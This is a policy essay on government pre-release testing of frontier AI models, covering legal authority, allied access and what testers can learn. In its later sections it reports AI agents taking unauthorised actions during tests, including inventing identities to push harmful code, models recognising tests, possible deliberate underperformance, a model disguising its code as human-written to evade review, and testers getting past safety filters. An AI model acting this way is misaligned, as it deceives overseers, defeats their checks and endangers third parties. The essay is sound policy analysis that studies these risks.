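The risk from theft depends on how much access the government has. If testers use the model through an interface, someone who steals a password gets an account that the developer can close, whereas parameters stolen from an agency are a permanent copy of the model. Dozens of partners were already using Mythos Preview, so letting two or three agencies use it through an interface would have added little risk. The possibility of theft is a reason to keep parameters on the developer's machines wherever possible, but it doesn't justify denying officials access to the model.

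Better security against theft would not prevent misuse by the agency that reviews the model. The NSA could use an unreleased model to break into foreign networks during its 30 days of access. Clear limits on use would help, but the framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how strict its limits are.

### Whether a president needs a new law

A president who wants to make review compulsory needs a statute that allows it, and Ball and Frazier found none that clearly does. Their best candidate was the Defense Production Act, which lets a president give priority to defence contracts, pay for the production of critical materials and collect information from industry. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require tests of AI models, but Ball and Frazier doubt that it lets the government force a company to hand over a model. They think the laws on economic emergencies and communications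 fit even less well.

Most people who want compulsory approval agree that it would require a new law. Mark and Scher (2025), for example, argue for it in *Governing AI R&D* but conclude that Congress would have to authorize it. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Just Security expects courts to quickly stop a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. Although no court has ruled on whether a new law is needed, there is little doubt that it is.

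The export-control order against Anthropic is a harder case because the government did cite a statute. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order treats a foreigner's use of the model as a "release" of controlled technology. But a user only sends a question and reads the answer, without seeing the parameters or the source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. The essay calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain".

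Legion's lawsuit might have produced a ruling, but the company dropped it once Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)). The department could therefore try the same theory again.

Congress can remove the objection about authority by passing a law. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Some critics of the export order also want legislation. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, complains that nobody could have foreseen the order and that other companies with similar models received no such letter. He asks Congress to create a framework that would prevent a repeat, and he quotes Anthropic's view that the government should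 be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process.

### Prior restraint

A new licensing statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment. A prior restraint is a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak or publish. American courts are very hostile to such rules, even when the state could punish the same words afterwards. A developer challenging the statute on this ground would have to show that releasing a model is speech and that the licence is an unconstitutional prior restraint.

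Legal writers disagree about whether a model is speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and sets a model's limits. Noble and McSherry rely on 1990s court cases on encryption, which helped establish that computer code can be speech.

On the other side, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that a model's parameters are mainly instructions for machines. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the parameters or can read them. It also argues that a model's answers are not its maker's speech, since a chatbot can output facts and opinions that nobody at the company knows or shares. Mark and Scher point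 out that the best-known encryption case, *Bernstein*, does not bind other courts.

Even if a model is speech, requiring a licence to release it might be constitutional. Mark and Scher distinguish a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, from an administrative one, which works more like a permit system. They expect courts to treat the approval of AI models as the administrative kind and to allow it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court accepted that a state could review films before they were shown, but only if the review was brief, the censor had to justify a ban, and a court could decide promptly.

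A more recent dispute offers limited support for the same conclusion. The State Department required approval before a company could post files for 3D-printed guns online. The trial court treated the files as speech but found that the rule was aimed at national security, not at any message (Midpage's *Defense Distributed v. United States*). The appeals court let the rule stand for the time being because of the security interest, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

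The free-speech objection is much less settled than the one about statutory authority. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends that any licensing law include First Amendment protections whether or not parameters turn out to be speech. This advice is also sensible because protections such as a short deadline, a burden of proof on the government and quick access to a judge would make it harder for officials to trade approval for favours.

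Courts would probably give the most protection against the abuse Loesel fears most. Lawfare's essay calls the free-speech objection to safety laws "quite weak" but accepts that judges would rightly strike down a law that stopped AI systems from criticising the government.

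## The case for including allied governments and financial supervisors

Americans argue mostly about what their own government should be able to see or block. Foreign governments and financial supervisors object that a model built in California can put their banks and ministries at risk, but an American company or the White House decides whether they can use it to prepare. They want the organisations an attack would hurt to have that access, wherever the developer is based.

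### How far the danger crosses borders

A bank in Frankfurt uses much the same operating systems and web browsers as a bank in New York, so an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview could pick targets in either city.

Trouble at one financial firm can also spread to others. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, Andrew Bailey (2026), the Governor of the Bank of England, warned that faster discovery of flaws could hurt many firms at once through the suppliers and software they share. He added that countries differ in how well they can withstand and recover from an attack, so an incident in one could do damage in others. If he is right, it is in American banks' own interest for European banks to find their flaws early.

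Outsiders' losses are limited, though, because they still benefit when partners repair shared software. When Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, every Windows user can install the repair, including the Bundesbank. But no partner will repair software that a German bank wrote for itself decades ago, so a bank without access loses most on its most unusual systems. Schaefer (2026) reports in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* that Paul Timmers, a former European Commission official, worries about the financial sector's reliance on ageing software.

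Exposure is also a poor basis for deciding which countries should get access, because nearly every country is exposed. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions and contacts with about 70 more. Giving an unreleased model to all of them would be reckless, so supporters of wider access need another criterion, such as technical skill or a record of keeping secrets.

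### What Bailey, Nagel and the Commission asked for

People who asked for "access to Mythos" in 2026 wanted different things. Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, began by asking Anthropic to brief the board on the flaws Mythos was finding in the financial system, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board* in May. The briefing would be for finance ministries and central banks from the G20 group of major economies, and none of them would get to use the model. No date was public when the plan became known, and no public account of the briefing had appeared by early December.

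In *Growth and regulation*, a July speech at London's Mansion House, Bailey (2026) also argued that countries must coordinate the testing of frontier models much better before the models "go into wide circulation". Public authorities would test a model first, followed by operators of critical national infrastructure. He named AISI as Britain's strength at the first stage, so he was asking for access for technical institutes more than for the Bank's own supervisors.

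Bailey's letter to G20 finance ministers on 31 August was more modest. He wrote that many jurisdictions "do not have the protocols in place" to manage the development and release of frontier models (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). The Financial Stability Board summarised his request as a call for steps to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment", and said it was considering what it could do itself. In his July letter to MPs, Bailey called some restriction on access "an important component of managing the risks", and he has never argued for open access.

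Joachim Nagel, president of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, was more concerned with fairness. Nagel (2026) opened *Already here, not yet everywhere*, a speech at a conference in Rome on 21 April, with William Gibson's remark that the future is here but not very evenly distributed. He said there that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). "Institutions" could include supervisors, but competitive distortions arise between companies, so this is mainly an argument for giving banks access to the model.

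Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, wanted the Commission and European governments to make an official request to Anthropic, "or rather the United States", so that Europe could "also benefit from the insights" (Devdiscourse's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*). It-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* paraphrases the Bundesbank as warning that European banks would otherwise be defenceless against a new level of cyberattack. That seems too strong, because many of the repairs reach everyone.

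Nagel's worry about competition was well founded, at least in London. Harriet Rees, who is chief information officer of Starling Bank and advises the British government on AI in banking, told Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos by mid-July, mainly the British arms of American lenders. British banks were therefore competing in the same city with American banks that were mostly alone in being able to search their own systems with Mythos.

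The British banks still had other strong tools. Bailey told MPs that Mythos was "no longer the only model of its kind", since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump. Nathanaël Benjamin, a Bank of England director, said that firms were already testing such capabilities on their own systems (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The banks were at a disadvantage, but probably a smaller one than the headlines about Mythos suggested.

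The European Commission wanted access for a public body. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, stressed the need for "a clear picture on the potential risks" and said that Mythos was "not one off", Agence Europe reported. Like Bailey, he called the new models a shared challenge for countries, and said the Commission was stepping up talks with partners, including the United States.

India's requests mixed these aims. According to Retail Banker International, the country's central bank considered direct talks with Anthropic, while its payments body sought early access with a few banks to look for unknown flaws.

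### The EU's wait for Mythos

The Commission began seeking access soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. At that stage, Anthropic planned to give European banks the model within days or weeks, subject to security checks, sources told Reuters. Japan's largest banks had it by May, The Next Web reported, so access was not limited to US organizations.

On 11 May Regnier said that the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access. OpenAI had offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, to the AI Office and to European governments and businesses, along with security briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". The offer was also good marketing against Anthropic, but it gave Europeans a strong model to use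 while they waited for access to Anthropic's.

Anthropic may not have been free to make the same offer. Schaefer reports that Washington opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds, which would explain why Theurer wanted Europe to approach the US government. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that Europe could not claim strategic autonomy "if Washington decides which AI models we are allowed to see".

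At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model. Anthropic and the Commission were still negotiating how the European side would keep it secure when the US export order of 12 June cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5.

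American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. By 27 June the US government had cleared Anthropic to restore it to some of them (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic said it had begun giving Mythos 5 to organisations outside the United States and was coordinating further access with the US government.

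ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Selected partners had already been using the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not use (Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026)).

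It isn't clear whether the EU's legal powers helped. They had been in force since August, and Anthropic knew it. But AFP reported that Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and ENISA, the agency that got the model, can't fine anyone. The export order clearly mattered more to the timing. ENISA couldn't use an offer from Anthropic while the company's own government forbade foreign access, and a European fine could hardly have lifted that ban.

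### The dispute over AISI's access

Britain seemed to be in a much better position, because AISI had tested Mythos Preview early and published some of the best evidence about it. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give the models to AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays Politico's finding that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

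The White House wants to review American frontier models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official told Politico that this was because "they're American companies" and that the administration had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Trump had complained that "globalist" organisations should not interfere with American models, and the companies did not object to the request (Kommersant, 2026, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*).

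The official's claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos Preview, unless American agencies had gone first each time and AISI had still received access before launch. In September, AISI got access only after the models were on sale. "America first in the queue" can therefore mean a short delay for an ally or no early access, depending on how long the American tests take and when the developer launches.

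AISI could presumably use these three models after launch like any other customer, but it lost the chance to test them while its findings could still have changed the product. It perhaps also lost access to the versions with fewer safeguards that testers often get. Mythos 5.1 was probably a bigger loss, because Anthropic gives its Mythos models only to approved users. Kommersant reports that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 after the White House's request. But Kelly wrote on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month, and Mythos 5.1 already existed on 10 September, so the restriction may have come before the request.

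The administration dropped the request about two and a half weeks after it became public. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Mike Butcher (2026) called the reversal "a big win for the UK" and expected Britain to push next for tougher AI security and international rules. But the Straits Times carried no confirmation from OpenAI or Anthropic that they would share their models, and by early December no one had publicly confirmed that AISI's tests of their unreleased models had resumed.

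A reasonable argument for letting American agencies go first is that if a model finds a flaw in a US military network, the network's owners will want to repair it before anyone abroad can find it. But a head start of a week or so would provide most of that benefit. Making AISI wait longer could deprive the United States of useful findings, because AISI is much better funded than CAISI and may notice things that the American testers miss. The two institutes could also run their tests at the same time.

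### Reasons to keep the circle small

Giving more organizations access to a model increases the chance of a leak. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic was trying to reserve Mythos for the best outside testers "while minimizing leak risk and bureaucratic drag". Law called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" but said AISI had "a proven track record".

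It is sensible to ask for a track record, since skilled and careful testers find more and leak less. But a new body can't build a track record without access to models. A developer could start it on a less sensitive model, or one that is already public, and extend its access if the work is good. Law's argument also doesn't justify what happened in September, when AISI had to wait because of its nationality despite having the best record of any foreign tester.

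Supervisors may also lack the staff to use a model well. The MP Bobby Dean asked in July whether the Bank of England had the knowledge to oversee critical technology suppliers, and Benjamin replied that colleagues had "entire divisions" of specialists in operational resilience. These specialists know how to keep a bank running when its systems fail, but presumably few have spent much time finding out what a frontier model can do. Bailey told the MPs that others knew much more about these attacks than he did.

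The rapid turnover of models makes the shortage worse. Bailey gave them "a shelf life of only about two or three months" before something more powerful replaces them. A central bank that spent three months on contracts, secure computers and training would often end up studying a superseded model, as ENISA did. It makes more sense for most supervisors to rely on a technical institute, and the Bank of England already draws on AISI's expertise. This is less help to countries without one.

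The most serious objection is that a government that learns of an unrepaired flaw can use it to spy on others instead of warning the software's maker, and many governments have agencies that would prefer to do so. The G20, whose finance ministries and central banks were to hear Anthropic's briefing, includes China and Russia. Anthropic had counted 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May, according to Bailey's letter to MPs. Some of these will be false alarms, but a list of the real, unrepaired ones would be extremely valuable to an attacker.

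Giving access only to close allies reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because allies also spy. But excluding allies hurts the United States too. Rees responded to the shortage of Mythos by urging Britain to build its own models and to form relationships with AI companies in other countries, "such as those in China and France". If an American administration wants its allies to depend on American AI, cutting off their access without warning gives them a reason not to.

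### Sharing findings without the model

Governments could get much of what they need without touching the model. What a developer or tester can safely tell them depends on how specific the finding is:

- Test scores and comparisons with earlier models show how urgent the problem is and give attackers little help.
- General lessons cover matters such as which kinds of weakness a model finds most often and how long the repairs take. A central bank could use them to plan without knowing about any particular flaw.
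- Details of an unrepaired flaw should normally go only to the people who can repair it, and to a few others who must protect systems in the meantime.

Bailey's briefing could have covered the first two safely, even with the whole G20 present. The third, a list of unrepaired flaws, is riskier. In one respect, sharing it is more dangerous than letting the recipient use the model through an interface, because Anthropic can later close the recipient's account but can't take back the list.

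A smaller forum, such as the G7's Cyber Expert Group, would suit the sensitive findings better. The Bank of England and the US Treasury jointly chair the group, which was planning in July to speed up and expand its work on AI. The US Treasury also helped design the American review, so it could pass warnings from that review to allied supervisors if the unpublished framework permits.

However, findings are a poor substitute for access to the model in two cases. An institute like AISI exists to check developers' claims about their own models, and it can't do that from a summary the developer wrote. For a bank, nobody else's findings cover the software that only it uses.

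An institute that already has the model could partly solve the bank's problem by running the model on the bank's systems at the supervisor's request and reporting the flaws to the bank. The Next Web reported that some supervisors wanted either direct access or a "regulator-mediated equivalent", and this arrangement would be one form of the second. Few organisations would hold the model, and a medium-sized bank would not need a team of specialists. But an institute could serve only a few banks at a time, and it would have to take staff off its other tests.

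Mythos runs on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which Retail Banker International saw as an obstacle to India's plan to test it on local data. A foreign bank that uses the model would also have to send an American company the code it most wants to protect, and possibly a list of its worst weaknesses. The bank faces this risk whether it uses the model directly or through an institute, so some supervisors may prefer a slightly weaker model that their banks can run in their own country.

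## What testers can learn before release and what access they need

Every argument for giving AISI, the NSA, the AI Office or a central bank early access depends on testers being able to learn something useful from a model before its release. Sceptics think a government team with a few days may only confirm what the developer already knows. Most of the public evidence comes from Britain, because AISI has published its scores while CAISI was told to pause its public reports.

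### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview two kinds of hacking test. The simpler kind is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, so a token limit restricts how much computing the model can use.

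A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to link dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also used "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI had counted only complete takeovers, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

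The testers left the network undefended, put the model inside it at the start, and did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The model's scores were still rising at the token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better than AISI did.

Mythos Preview also failed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned against reading much into this, since the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the network. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model, and it solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that no model had done so before.

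The newer checkpoint also solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. This improvement could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, ten attempts with each would produce a gap of three or more about a quarter of the time. Small samples can show that a model is able to do something, but they can't reliably rank two similar models.

A model's score on a simulated network is a poor forecast of damage, because damage also depends on the model's safeguards, the attackers' skill and how fast defenders make repairs. Epoch AI relays a reasonable objection from people who think the fuss about Mythos was excessive: GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, yet no cyber catastrophe followed its launch. But AISI's tests did show whether Anthropic's claims about Mythos were roughly right, which mattered a lot in April.

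### Safeguards on or off

A tester who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs a version that doesn't refuse. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has filters that detect requests about hacking and, on most interfaces, pass them to an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8.

One test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models required turning known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88 percent), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 9 percent. Since Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, a government tester with access only to Fable 5 would probably have recorded a score near 9 percent.

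That score would fairly describe what an ordinary customer could do on launch day, but it would badly underestimate what someone could do after stealing the model's parameters or getting past the filters.

To test the safeguards, testers need the exact version that the public will get, because small differences can matter. Anthropic ran a public competition in which hackers attacked filters on Opus 4.8 that were very similar to Fable 5's. The company cautions that the two sets are not identical, because one component is specific to each model.

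The choice of tasks also affects what testers can learn. If a model fails to write malicious software, the tester has to know whether the safeguards stopped it or it couldn't do the job. Anthropic therefore chose tasks that its older models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure by Fable 5 would suggest that the safeguards had stopped it.

Tests without safeguards can also underestimate what a model can do. For its tests on biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic trained a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, meant to comply with any request. It still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks the effect was too small to change its conclusions. If testers can read the model's reasoning, they can check it for signs that the model held back.

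A government institute therefore needs two versions of a model, and it will usually get them at different times. The developer can share the version without safeguards while still training the model. It can share the launch version only after finishing the safeguards, which may be days before release. AISI had early checkpoints of Mythos 5 for its hacking tests, but only what it called a "compressed testing window" for the safeguards of Fable 5.

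### What each form of access adds

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access into three levels, which RUSI adopted for its own framework:

- **AL1, or black-box access:** testers send the model requests and read its answers, with only basic documentation.
- **AL2, or grey-box access:** testers can also see some of the model's internal workings, train it further on their own data and read more detailed documents.
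- **AL3, or white-box access:** testers can inspect everything, including the parameters, and get comprehensive records of how the developer built and tested the model.

RUSI then rated how much each type of access would help someone steal, alter or misuse the model. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and three workshops, and RUSI calls them indicative. Google supported the project. RUSI left government regulators and open-weight models out of its scope, so applying the ratings to a body like the AI Office requires some care, although a stolen password does much the same damage whoever it belonged to.

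The table combines these ratings with what testers can learn from each form of access.

| Access | Question it can answer | What it leaves open | Risks that RUSI rates high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's test results | What did the developer test, and do its conclusions follow? | Whether the results are right, and what nobody tested | Accidental exposure of sensitive findings |
| Interface, safeguards on | What could an ordinary customer get from the model? | What the model could do without safeguards | Discovery of ways past the safeguards |
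| Interface, safeguards off | What can the model do when it doesn't refuse? | Whether the launch safeguards will hold | Not rated separately |
| Further training of the model | Can training bring out hidden abilities? | Whether an outsider could do the same | Tampering, removal of safeguards, use in attacks |
| Reading the parameters and internal activity | Does the model hide abilities or recognise tests? | What later tools and prompts will add | Theft, accidental exposure |
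| Servers that run the model | Could someone steal the model or tamper with it there? | How the model itself behaves | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the test |

A briefing from the developer's staff comes below all of these, and adds little security risk as long as nobody describes unrepaired flaws.

Written results are easier to check, but a company can make a model look safer than it is by reporting only scores from tests with safeguards on. Some evaluators get much less than full results. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal ones.

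The main weakness of testing over an interface is that nobody can try every possible request. Charnock and colleagues note that the results depend heavily on how skilfully the tester prompts the model, and that this method has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off only by a particular trigger. If the tester has a version without safeguards, a dishonest employee could also use it for an attack.

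AL2 access helps testers find rare answers by showing them the probability of each token the model could choose next. With these probabilities, a tester may be able to spot a dangerous answer that the model gives once in several hundred tries without having to ask several hundred times. But someone can also use the probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design, which developers like to keep secret.

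Training the model on new data is a more aggressive test that can bring out abilities prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper estimate of how dangerous the model is. RUSI considers permission to alter a model the riskiest kind of access, because someone could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. This danger is easy to contain if testers work on a separate copy that no customer will use, although a stolen copy would still be a problem.

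AL3 access allows the most accurate tests but carries the greatest risk of theft. A developer can reduce that risk by letting testers study the model's inner workings through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. RUSI also recommends logins that expire automatically, records of each session and vetting of testers, and it makes the developer and the tester jointly responsible for many of these precautions.

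Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 access for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a sudden large advance or when the decision to release depends on the results. This is sensible, but officials can't always tell in advance which kind of model they have. The best compromise seems to be to start testers with interface access to a version without safeguards, since this answers the most urgent question without exposing the parameters. Testers could then ask for deeper access to settle a specific doubt.

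### What governments found in models released since June

AISI had no early access to the four September models in the table below. One of them, Mythos 5.1, was the first major model a company had withheld from the institute before launch, according to the Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

| Release | Time for government testers | Version tested | Published finding | What the developer changed |
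|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 9 June | AISI: length not published | Early checkpoints | Hacking ability similar to Mythos Preview | No change reported |
| Fable 5, 9 June | AISI: a few hours, then about two more days, before its interim findings | Final launch safeguards | Partial ways past the cyber safeguards | Launched anyway; promised further improvements |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | US officials: 12 days between planned and actual broad launch | Not published | None | Started with a small group of partners |
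| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | AISI: none; comparable US organisations had access | None by AISI | None before release | Not known |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | AISI: none; US authorities were to test first | Not published | None | Not known |

For Mythos 5, AISI used a new simulated network called "Doing Life", which has basic protections such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has got past step 21 of 23, which Mythos 5 reached more consistently than the others. Mythos 5 matched the newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, with 6 successes in 10 attempts, but failed Cooling Tower, which Mythos Preview had solved.

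In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview. On the Firefox test, for example, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88 percent of trials, compared with 71 percent for Mythos Preview. AISI's results may differ because of chance, the choice of tasks or the early checkpoints AISI used. They are still useful because they show that the newer model wasn't better at everything, which the public would not have learned from Anthropic's tests alone.

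The test of Fable 5's safeguards is better evidence that government testers can add something. By 5 June, Anthropic's public competition had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which the company thinks took around 1,000 hours. Only two succeeded, both on simpler tasks. A private competition on Fable 5 itself had received 2,000 submissions, none successful. Within a few hours, AISI's testers found a way to get answers to individual harmful questions. About two days later, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

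This doesn't prove AISI's testers were better. The competition counted only completed tasks, and AISI had not completed a long attack. The competitors also lacked some useful tools, such as the ability to rewind a conversation after the filters had blocked it. AISI warned that the time it needed did not show how strong the safeguards were relative to other models'. But Anthropic had said it expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and AISI's partial success came quickly enough to justify more testing.

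Anthropic released Fable 5 while AISI was still working on it. Three days later the Commerce Department issued its export-control order, which RUSI says arose partly from a disagreement over a perceived flaw in the model's safeguards. No public source links that flaw to AISI's findings. But if officials and the company had agreed before the launch on how serious such flaws were, the government might have had less reason to cut off customers afterwards.

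The most worrying government finding about Mythos 5 became public in August, two months after its release. AISI had run 122 hacking tests with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). In 10 of them, AI agents took 19 actions that nobody had authorised, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a genuine open-source project, and made up false identities to win over the maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

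AISI said its set-up did not reflect commercial use. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed. It paused some external hacking tests and tightened containment and monitoring. In a later Anthropic simulation, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautions that the simulation doesn't predict real-world behaviour, and the improvement may have had other causes. This is still the clearest public case in 2026 of a developer changing its practices after a government test.

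It also exposes a danger that RUSI's ratings don't cover, because they deal with what people might do with access to a model. Here the model itself caused the trouble during an official test. An institute that tests dangerous abilities on a version without safeguards needs good containment of its own, especially if it connects the model to the internet.

### Short deadlines and rare successes

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. The 30-day maximum under Executive Order 14409 would allow about 20 business days if the developer granted all 30 days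 and the testers could start at once.

Testers also need enough attempts to catch things that a model does only occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts. Each attempt then has a 99 percent chance of failing, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each attempt:

| Attempts | Chance of seeing no success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90 percent |
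| 100 | 37 percent |
| 300 | 5 percent |

If a model can carry out an attack in 1 percent of attempts, a test of ten attempts, the number AISI used for The Last Ones, would miss that ability about 90 percent of the time. The ability could still matter a great deal to an attacker, who could automate 1,000 attempts and expect about ten successes. It would matter less if each failure alerted the victim.

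The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the tester uses the same poor prompt each time, 300 failures may reflect the prompt more than the model's ability. Varying the prompts and tools is therefore better than repeating the same test. Counting the steps completed also helps, because a model that often reaches step 30 of 32 is probably close to finishing.

Cost can also limit the number of attempts. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long simulated attack with Opus 4.6. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $25,500, and 300 attempts at each of 20 attacks would cost $510,000, or 5 percent of CAISI's annual budget. A developer could remove much of this cost barrier by giving government testers free use of the model. It should also lift the usual limits on how many requests a customer can send, because those limits can keep testers from collecting enough results.

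Longer testing also requires more support from the developer's staff and may delay the launch. If the developer keeps improving its model during the 20 days, it may release something quite different from what the testers saw.

### What can change after the test

A model can become more dangerous after release even if its parameters stay the same, because people learn how to prompt it and build better software around it. This software, often called scaffolding, lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. Testers can't try a model before release with scaffolding that nobody has built yet. According to RUSI, which cites Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group combined a commercially available model with its own scaffolding in late 2025 and automated most of an operation against about 30 targets.

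Test results also go out of date because new models arrive so fast. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human would need. Its latest estimates of the doubling time for this length are close to METR's figure of 4.2 months for software tasks. A finding that one model is safe enough is therefore weak evidence about its successor half a year later.

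Developers sometimes change the product itself after release. Two days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic altered the safeguards that limit the model's use for building rival AI models. Such changes may well be improvements, and these safeguards did not concern hacking. But a government that had tested the launch version would have to test again to know whether its findings still applied.

The version that testers see before launch may also differ from the one released. Anthropic did much of its biological and chemical risk testing on an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but did not compare the two directly. Government testers could reduce this uncertainty by repeating a few of their most important tests on the final version, which takes far less time than repeating them all.

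A harder problem is that models may recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only because it detects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. Apollo Research raised the concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have shown a low rate of deception because it recognised the tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 also recognised tests at significant rates and didn't always mention this in its reasoning. The company thinks this probably didn't undermine its overall conclusions about the model's behaviour, but expects the problem to grow.

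AL3 access can partly address the problem of models recognizing tests. Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and suppressed them in experiments. A government tester who can only send requests and read answers can't do this. This is probably the best argument for giving institutes deeper access than they need for hacking tests. In those tests, a model's awareness of the test matters less as long as it tries its best. But a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so the argument applies to those tests to some extent too.

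A review timed to the public launch also comes too late for some risks. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release. The model once tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, and another time it reported that a software release was healthy without checking properly. Neither incident was catastrophic, but both happened at the company building the model's successors.

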